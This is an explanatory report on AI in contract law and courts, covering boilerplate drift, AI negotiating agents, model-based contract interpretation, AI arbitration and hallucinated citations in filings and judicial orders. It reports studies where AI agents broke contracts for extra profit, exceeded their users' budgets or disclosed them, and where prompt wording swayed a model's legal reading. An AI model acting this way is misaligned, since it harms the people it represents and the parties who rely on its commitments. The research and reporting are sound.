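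In 2000 the hedge fund Elliott Associates, which had bought defaulted Peruvian debt at a discount, persuaded a court in Brussels to accept the aggressive reading of the clause, and Peru settled. The ruling "roiled the sovereign-debt world", according to *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014), yet in a large majority of later deals the lawyers did not try to exclude that interpretation. Argentina defaulted in 2001 and persuaded most of its creditors to accept reduced bonds. An affiliate of Elliott then used the clause against it. From 2011, courts in New York ruled that Argentina could not pay the creditors who had accepted the reduced bonds unless it also paid in full those who had refused them. Argentina defaulted again in July 2014, although it had sent the money for the reduced bonds to a bank. In 2016 it agreed to pay four of the main holdouts about $4.65 billion.

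*The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) reports that meaningful revisions of the clause began to appear only in late 2014, after borrowers had issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected version. Choi and colleagues' explanation is that lawyers who use a term by rote stop thinking about what it communicates. Small differences in wording then accumulate, and nobody can say what they are for. Choi and colleagues call a term that has lost most of its meaning this way a contractual black hole. A litigant can pick one of these accidental variations and win with a reading the market rejects.

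Sophisticated borrowers with expensive lawyers will evidently sign clauses whose effect they do not know. The episode is weaker evidence that changes in meaning go unnoticed, because published judgments changed the clause's meaning and the whole market discussed them.

AI drafting could make black holes more or less common. A model trained on old contracts will tend to reproduce their empty clauses, and repeated AI editing may add new errors. But *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* lists a lack of investment in research among the reasons law firms left the clause alone, and an AI system could do such research cheaply by comparing every version of a clause with every ruling on it.

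Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, considers how the theory applies to trade associations and form sellers, which supply standard terms for other people's contracts. The developer of an AI model that drafts leases for thousands of small landlords would also be such a supplier. If the model usually left out some duty to repair, most of the landlords' tenants would go without it, even though no landlord had decided to withhold it.

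### Agents that negotiate for people

Large companies already let AI agents negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Once both sides use agents, it matters whether the side with the weaker model gets worse terms, and whether that side can tell.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested having its Claude models trade belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the models interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and might buy, then traded in an online marketplace. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal. In the run whose deals were to be honored, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners later handed over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

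Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

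The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made. The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods with their employer's money, so they may have had little reason to look closely. A tenant or a small supplier would care more, but nobody would rerun their negotiation with a better agent to show what it could have obtained.

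*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and real estate in which the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with sales in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker agents paid up to 2 percent more, and sellers with weaker agents earned 9.5 percent less on average. Some of the losses occurred because weaker buyers' agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and then accepted prices above the listed one. The smallest model in the main comparison exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases.

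AI agents built on better models rarely accept contracts that lose money for one party. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 percent and the best tier never. But a better model did not reliably win a larger share of the gains. Alibaba's best Qwen model was the weakest seller when it faced the other companies' top models, and kept only 27 percent of the gains.

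The negotiations in which the same model acted for both sides matter more for substantive drift. Neither side had the better agent, but buyers received on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. If one company's models handled most sales in a market, buyers or sellers as a group could do steadily worse even though the law of sales had not changed. Comparing individual deals would not reveal this because everyone in the group would get similar terms. Liang and Xu caution that, in their design, the patience written into the agents' instructions mattered far more than the choice of developer, explaining 90 percent of the variation in who gained.

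Those instructions usually come from the user, and people differ in how well they write them. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents in *Agentic Interactions*, and compared the results with direct bargaining between humans. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more unequal than the humans'. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue what one actually wants "machine fluency".

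Contract law does little about any of this. Courts seldom ask whether a price was fair, and usually hold people to bad bargains they or their agents made.

### Signature and performance

A signature is supposed to show that somebody agreed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, however, a 1999 model statute that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Its drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but the same provision now covers an AI agent that negotiates a lease, which makes it an example of policy drift.

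People could still insist on approving each deal, but this can reduce the gains from it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI system that could advise them, comment on their own proposals or act in their place. The system's proposals created larger joint gains than the players' own. Groups did best when it acted for them, because players who only received its advice often changed or ignored it. Such results give a company a reason to remove the human reader even if the law would let it keep one.

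In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Unless prompted, the agents left out clauses covering what should happen if something went wrong. They also broke their contracts for extra profit in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, even when the other side cooperated and the contract was easy to keep. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against breach cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

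These results support one premise of the shared-law argument, since agents that break promises when nothing stops them have a use for courts and penalties. They also suggest that AI agents will write contracts with many gaps, so somebody will have to decide what a contract requires when something happens that it does not cover.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in American states, a court may fill such gaps by looking at how the parties have carried out the contract and at the regular practices of their trade. Express terms prevail over both, but a phrase like "prompt inspection" is open to interpretation. If AI agents make most of the purchases in a trade and inspect deliveries within minutes, their habit can become the trade's regular practice. A shopkeeper in that trade who inspects a delivery the next morning could then be too late to complain.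 Consumers would be safer, because the code applies a trade's practices only to people who work in the trade or should know about those practices.

### Asking a model what a contract means

When parties disagree about a contract term, judges have traditionally turned to dictionaries, earlier decisions and evidence of what the parties intended. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could help judges estimate the meaning of contract language more cheaply than existing methods, and well enough for many cases.

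Arbel and Hoffman tried this on contracts from real litigation. One was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the day a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. When they asked an OpenAI model, it assigned a probability of nearly 95 percent to "second" as the next word in its answer. In another test, GPT-4 put one side's chances at 10 percent based on the contract alone. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT Will Come for Partners’ Work in Contract Law, Says Prof* reports that the figure rose to 75 percent once the model also had the contents of a phone call from the trial evidence.

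In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) repeated several of these tests and got different answers. OpenAI had retired the model used in the prenuptial test, and the replacement it recommended favored the first filing by more than two to one. The replacement preferred the second filing again if its sentence happened to begin "the date of the". When they made the question multiple choice, versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 mostly picked option A, whichever date it stood for.

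Arbel and Hoffman had also examined an insurance clause to see whether "flood" covered man-made disasters. They converted the clause and related terms into lists of numbers, which models use to represent text, and measured the distances between these lists. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied two technical choices, the point from which to measure and the way to scale the results. The four combinations gave four different outcomes, one of which reversed the original finding. Another critique, *Not ready for the bench* (2025), found that slight changes to a question's format could change a model's conclusion, and warned that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this.

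Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and a current one is unlikely to choose option A regardless of what the option says. But greater ability does not remove the problem seen with the retired model, where the same question about the same clause got a different answer because a company had updated its product. If courts relied on such answers, every update could alter the substance of contracts already in force, without any judge having changed their mind.

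Critics had also objected that nobody can check a model's reading, because there is no independent record of what a contract means. Arbel and Hoffman have since found a partial way around this, which Hoffman describes in *Contract MadLibs*. They took signed agreements, such as a talent agency's deal with a rapper, and hid one negotiated term. Then they invented a dispute in which that term would matter and asked people and AI models to pick it from four options. About 465 members of the public were right about half the time, compared with 88 percent for the AI models.

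The models also scored 68 percent when they were given only the dispute and not the contract. Much of their success therefore came from prior information about the usual terms of that type of contract. In a larger test of 119 commercial contracts, the models scored 87 percent overall, but all six got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a term that is standard in the market.

Those five errors matter more for human protection than the high average. People who negotiate an unusual term generally do so because the usual one does not suit them, and a model that fills gaps with the market norm will tend to undo part of what they negotiated. Checking with a second model would offer little protection, since all six agreed on the wrong answer, as one would expect in a legal monoculture. Human experts make the same kind of mistake, although the lawyers disagreed with one another.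 On a contract for bottles, lawyers scored 37.5 percent against the public's 61.6, because many chose what they took to be the industry's normal arrangement.

The norm may also change. Today's models learned it mostly from contracts between people. If AI agents come to write most contracts, the usual term will be whatever suits those agents' principals, or the agents themselves, and a court that used that term to fill a gap in a family's lease would repeat the error of the invented tribunal with its one-hour notice. Hoffman accepts that the method does not easily extend to contracts that only AI systems have written, but expects the large stock of human contracts to allow a few years to work on the problem.

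Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties could name in the contract the model that will interpret it, much as they now choose which state's law applies. Both sides could query the model before signing to see how it would fill any gaps. Between two companies, this might prevent many disputes. In a standard-form contract, however, the company would choose the model, test its draft, and leave out whatever the model would decide in the company's favor. A contract that outlived the named model would also have the problem of the prenuptial test.

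### AI arbitrators

A contract can also include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. American courts enforce these clauses under a 1925 federal statute, including against consumers and employees, and will not normally set aside an award just because the arbitrator misread the contract. Most awards are private and bind only the parties, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if arbitrators began to read a common clause differently.

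On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) began offering an AI arbitrator. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool from a major arbitration body that generates awards. The tool handles construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), it reviews the submissions, extracts the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award, which a human then reviews. The AAA-ICDR trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and says it calibrated the tool with human arbitrators (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

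Other bodies have been more cautious. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) surveyed nine arbitral institutions, including the AAA-ICDR. Several have issued guidance on how parties and arbitrators may use AI, but some have no specific guidance.

Both parties must opt in to the AI arbitrator, and an official told Mayer Brown's audience that "no one can force you to do it". Two building firms with a modest dispute may well prefer a quick, cheap decision. But AAA-ICDR plans to extend the service to other industries and types of case, and to larger claims. If it ever covered consumer contracts and accepted consent given in advance, customers could consent through a line in the standard terms, and few would know they had done so.

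When AI drafts or interprets a contract, the human reviewer is the main safeguard, but courts may find it hard to tell how much review took place. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without glaring errors like invented citations. As the systems improve, glaring errors will become rarer, and the remaining errors will look like ordinary judgment.

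### Help for people who sign without reading

The same technology could put ordinary people in a better position than ever before. Hardly anyone reads standard terms because reading them takes hours and changes nothing. A personal agent could read them all in seconds, flag a lease that shortens the notice period and find a landlord whose lease does not. If many tenants had such agents, landlords would for the first time have a reason to compete over the small print. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that unequal agents will create new inequality, but points out that online platforms already have tremendous power over their users and that agents could greatly reduce it.

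A company's own terms can also work against it when disputes become cheaper to bring. The delivery company DoorDash required its couriers to arbitrate individually, probably expecting few to bother. When lawyers filed more than 5,000 claims at once, the company faced about $9.5 million in fees and tried to avoid arbitration. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate. AI agents could organize such claims with far less effort. Companies still wrote the terms, so they responded to cases like this one by rewriting their clauses to let arbitrators handle claims in batches.

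How much people gain will depend on the quality of their agents and on whether they have alternatives. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers with small models on their phones bargaining against merchants with large models in the cloud. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. If every landlord in a city offers the same AI-drafted lease, a tenant's agent can explain the one-hour notice clause but cannot find a lease without it.

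## How AI text enters court decisions

Most of the evidence on AI text in court decisions comes from American courts, where several people shape a ruling. Lawyers propose wording in their briefs. The judge's law clerk, often a recent graduate, researches the question and may write the first draft. The judge revises and signs the ruling, and later courts may follow it as precedent. AI text can enter at any of these steps, and a different person is responsible for catching mistakes at each one.

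### Filings

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) randomly sampled 1,600 complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from federal civil cases filed between 2019 and 2026. They ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the flagged share then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. If the sample included about 200 complaints from each year, the 2026 figure represents about 36 flagged complaints.

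Over the same period, more people began to sue without a lawyer. Their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, had stayed near 11 percent for about two decades and reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The growth came in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to set out the facts clearly. Patent and securities fraud cases showed almost none. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the models at once, which left no comparison group.

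Many of these people probably could not have sued before, so the change may have improved their legal protection. It also gives judges more to read, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more documents and orders in their first six months than the earlier average.

Lawyers should check a filing before signing it, because under the federal rules their signature certifies that the legal arguments have some basis in law. Many have signed without checking. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) cites Charlotin's count of about 712 court decisions worldwide on content that AI had made up, some 90 percent of them from 2025. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 because she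 had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, had not verified it, and was not forthcoming when the court questioned her.

That court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that they had checked any AI text, but dropped the plan after critics objected that existing duties already covered this. According to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, has since become the first federal appeals court to require human review of every filing that uses AI.

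If the signer misses a problem, the other side's lawyer may catch it, and otherwise it is up to the court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) reports that the judges in a Sixth Circuit drug case grew suspicious of a court-appointed lawyer's brief because of its file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product for lawyers. The judges would not have had this clue if the file had been renamed.

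A human-review rule does little about filings that contain no false statement. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, lawyers describe receiving a draft agreement for the judge's approval that left out details that the judge's procedures required and that they had just discussed with the other side. They call such papers "the work of a bot concealed by a bar number". A licensed lawyer had signed or sent each document they complain about.

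### How well software recognizes AI text

Estimates of AI use in court depend heavily on the detector. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing is hard to classify because its narrow vocabulary and reused standard passages make human and machine drafts look more alike than they do in other kinds of writing.

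Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes Shah and Levy for relying on a test of Pangram that did not include legal text. It adds that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. Shah and Levy's results for older court complaints address part of this criticism. Pangram flagged just one of 800 real complaints from before ChatGPT was in wide use, so false alarms cannot easily explain a rise to 18 percent.

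The older complaints cannot show how much AI text Pangram missed, but evidence from mathematics suggests it could be a lot. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that a recent version of Pangram caught only about a third of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDFs, the format in which most lawyers file.

Stanford researchers started with filings in which judges had found invented citations, since AI had almost certainly helped write those. They then estimated what share of other filings resembled these more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in 2026. Because invented citations are a sign of careless use, this method may overlook people who used AI carefully.

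*The New Pro Se* (2026) measured three features of federal complaints that are typical of AI prose: even sentence length, certain favorite words and a varied vocabulary. The share of flagged complaints rose by a net 9.8 percent after AI tools arrived, and by 13.9 percent among complaints not written on a standard form. The study presents this measure as a proxy for AI use, not proof of it. All three projects found a steep rise, but their estimates differ too much to support a precise figure.

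### Research that the parties never see

The best evidence on judges is a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in four types of court, and 112 answered. About 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4 percent used one daily and another 17 percent weekly. With so few answers, chance alone could put the true share of users about nine percentage points higher or lower. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more willing to reply, or less willing to admit what they do.

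Research was the most common use, with 30 percent of judges using AI for it and 39.8 percent saying that others in their chambers did. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that only 1.8 percent, or about two judges, used AI to draft documents for the case record, such as orders and opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* notes that the vast majority said AI played no part in their rulings.

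That reassurance depends on treating research as separate from ruling. A judge who asks which cases define "reasonable notice" and receives a list of ten does not see the others. In Charlotin's informal trials with the French budget question, the models relied on a blog post because it was free to read. A research memo could have the same bias toward free sources even if it contained no errors.

Only the clerk and the judge can check such a memo. Lawyers can read and attack each other's briefs, but they do not see what happens in chambers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares the answer a judge privately gets from a model to an expert report that neither side requested and neither side's lawyer can challenge. It proposes that judges tell the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings they will use, or give the task to a neutral expert.

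Some judges have disclosed in their opinions that they consulted AI models. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a District of Columbia case about a dog left in a car, the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit has written separate opinions describing how he asked AI models what ordinary phrases mean. His disclosure allowed the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho to object, in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), that a chatbot is not "a lookup engine for American English", since developers train and tune it to give particular kinds of answer.

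Chambers have no common policy on AI use. About a third of the judges surveyed permit or encourage their staff to use AI, 20.4 percent forbid it, 17.6 percent discourage it without forbidding it, and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Nearly half of the judges surveyed said court administrators had not offered them any training.

### Drafts that judges did not write

AI text can also get into an order even when nobody in chambers uses AI. Busy American trial judges often ask the winning side to write a proposed order. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticized judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings still count as the court's own. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court adopted a lawyer's proposed order that cited nonexistent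 cases. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports that a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations.

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings in which they had missed errors from their staff's use of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern had used AI in the chambers of Julien Neals in New Jersey, and a law clerk in those of Henry Wingate in Mississippi.

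On July 20, 2025, Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. His order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and relied on statements by four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

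The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court took the order off the public record, substituted a corrected version with the original date, and called the mistakes "clerical". It refused the state's request to restore the original. In a letter answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, Wingate (2025) explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile public information from the case file. Someone then posted this early draft by accident before the usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He said he had removed the order so that nobody would cite it in future cases. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case.

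But the corrected order also cited a case that does not exist, and a local news site had questioned that citation in July 2025. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit canceled the longer-lasting injunction that had followed and sent the case to a different judge. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no penalty. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The teachers and students who had won the injunction lost its protection partly because of mistakes in the judge's chambers.

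The correction took fifteen months even though the losing side was a state government with its own lawyers and good reason to read the order closely. Those lawyers had attached the original order to a later motion, and the appeals court said it was "lucky" to have that copy. A tenant without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice the errors or keep a copy of the original order.

### Errors that a search can find

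CITP Blog's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts citation errors by what it takes to find them. A search of a case database shows that a cited case does not exist, or that the reference belongs to a different case. Finding a wrong page number or an inaccurate quotation requires the text of the opinion. The hardest error to find is a real, correctly cited case that does not support the writer's point, because the checker has to understand both the case and the argument.

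The substance of rulings can drift without any of these errors. Suppose the tribunal's AI system cites six real decisions on reasonable notice and describes each one accurately, but gives more weight to the three about server space than a human judge would. A citation check would find nothing wrong. The tenant can argue on appeal that the tribunal weighed the cases badly, but appeals courts usually defer to lower courts on matters of degree, and two human judges might well have differed by as much. Detecting a consistent lean would require comparing the ruling with many others.

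In the Wingate case, the Fifth Circuit found that the district court's order contained fabrications and misread Supreme Court decisions. Its opinion blamed the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for ignoring the governing law. The three appellate judges had the full record and could prove that a case did not exist, but they could not tell whether the faulty reasoning came from a person or a machine. Judge Wingate maintained that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appellate judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the result.

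### From ruling to precedent

If a ruling survives appeal or nobody appeals it, lawyers and research tools will find it and quote it in later cases, and its text may not indicate that AI helped write it. Appeals courts matter most here because their published opinions bind the courts below them, but the evidence about appeals courts is the weakest. Only six appellate judges answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who advise treating the judges' answers as anecdotes.

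*The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 federal appellate opinions that supposedly found signs of AI authorship. The article, published on the website of a company that sells professional courses, does not name the researchers, explain their method or give the share of opinions affected, so it cannot support an estimate. Any such study would also face the problems of detecting AI in complaints, and judges and clerks edit opinions much more heavily than most people edit complaints.

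### What happens if a judge delegates everything

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which the plaintiff sued a state judge for allegedly relying "wholly" on AI to decide his case. Judges are normally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, even malicious ones, but the immunity covers only judicial acts. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act.

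Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit, law professor Eugene Volokh reports on Reason. She defined a judicial act by its legal form, reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge and that this ruling concerned a case before the defendant. Judicial immunity would therefore apply even if the allegation were true.

The decision rests on judicial immunity and does not endorse AI judging. Immunity exists because losing parties would otherwise sue judges constantly. The plaintiff could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint, but he would need evidence of what happened in chambers. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that courts should not probe how an official reached a decision, and compared this to the protection judges already have. A litigant who suspects that a model wrote the ruling may have no way to find out.

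### Rules that reserve judging for humans

Several legal systems forbid what the Nevada plaintiff alleged. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 states that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The act classifies systems that help courts research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Under requirements the EU is phasing in, these systems must, among other things, be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand and override the output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt.

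In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court barred judges in the trial courts it supervises from using AI to arrive at any finding, order or judgment. Its policy also requires those courts to record each use of an AI tool and who verified the result. Quebec's 2026 guidelines also reserve judging for humans. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public.

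Interim guidance for American federal courts cautions against delegating decisions to AI but leaves each court to set its own policy. The Fifth Circuit added a warning in February 2026 after a trial judge told a newspaper about using AI in an election-law case. The court wrote that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource theirs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). A judge could avoid giving that impression by not disclosing AI use, which would make the use harder to check.

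Kerala's ban covers findings of fact as well as the final order, whereas the EU's standard would allow a system to select the cases, summarize the evidence and propose how the law applies, as long as a human makes the final decision. The EU rule is easier for a busy court to follow, but it permits most of the uses of AI that could cause drift. Kerala's register of AI use is the only one of these measures that would give an outsider something to inspect.

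In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted answers from ChatGPT in a decision about medical costs for an autistic child. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2024 that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, but it let the decision stand because the judge had reached it before consulting ChatGPT. That order was visible because the judge had disclosed the questions and answers.

### Whether a signature preserves judgment

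Agudo and colleagues (2024) had volunteers judge defendants in invented criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system, which was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made the volunteers less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. Judges also normally receive a draft opinion before forming their own view.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human. A clerk's draft may therefore influence a judge as much as an AI draft does. But clerks come from different schools, hold different opinions and usually leave after a year or two, so their leanings partly cancel out across a country's courts. Under a legal monoculture, AI drafts in thousands of chambers would lean the same way.

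Evidence from working judges is more encouraging. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether a judge received an algorithm's assessment of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received scores predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. The scores changed sentences, but judges kept their own view of youth and punishment and continued to show leniency to young offenders, whom the algorithm rated as high risk. They also appeared to use the scores less over time.

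Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a violent partner will strike again, and officers may raise the rating if they disagree. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that they kept the system's rating about 95 percent of the time. High agreement could mean that the ratings were good, but some women the system had rated as low risk were later killed.

A judge can ignore a risk score without doing any extra work. Rejecting a draft opinion means finding the cases it left out and writing another, which can take days, so the results from Wisconsin and Virginia probably understate how much judges would defer to AI drafts. A draft also includes only some of the facts, and a judge who never learns that a tenant has a disabled child cannot consider that fact. However, judges may defer less because they have long experience of revising clerks' work and their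 names appear on published opinions.

The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the requirement can make a flawed system look legitimate. He proposes that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests a simpler safeguard for courts, in which judges write down a tentative decision and their main reasons before they open the draft. Many courts lack the time for this. Saxena reports that some American judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning, leaving less than three minutes for each.

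## How AI systems decide cases differently from human judges

A judge who has three minutes for a case will probably sign a draft that looks competent, so the outcome depends largely on how the AI system that wrote the draft decides cases. Several researchers have studied this by giving AI models cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments.

### A war crimes appeal

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with a few details changed. The briefs argued a single, easily understood legal question. The materials varied between judges in whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent, and in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal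 question, yet the judges responded mainly to it. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, which was the reverse of the result for human judges.

Law students, like GPT-4o, had followed precedent more closely than judges did. Open Legal Blog Archive (2023) describes how Spamann and Kloehn ran the experiment on 91 students to test whether students could stand in for judges in such research, and concluded that they could not. If experience makes judges depart from precedent, GPT-4o's resemblance to students is a weakness. But the students and the model may have got the law right, while the judges let their feelings interfere.

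Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither worked. Their summary of the research, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the summary, and the two researchers edited it lightly. Claude suggested that such a system could be valuable in cases where emotion might cloud a judge's view, and the researchers added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

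The summary also suggests that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture, which an experiment with one model and one case cannot establish. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner gave a more plausible explanation. Models learn law from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story", in which rules and precedents produce the result. Judges seldom write that they felt sorry for a defendant, so a model trained on their opinions does not learn some of the reasons for their decisions.

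### A car accident and a cap on damages

When an accident involves more than one state, an American court must first choose which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a fictitious case about a car accident in either Kansas or Nebraska, where both people involved lived in the other state. The choice of law determined whether a cap on damages applied.

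For the experiment, some of the judges sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, that test pointed to the state where both people lived. Lawyers call Wyoming's approach a rule and South Dakota's a standard, because South Dakota's wording leaves judges more room to weigh the circumstances.

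In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same problem to several AI models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, although some other models made mistakes. The judges were right in 52 percent of cases, about as often as if they had picked one of the two states at random.

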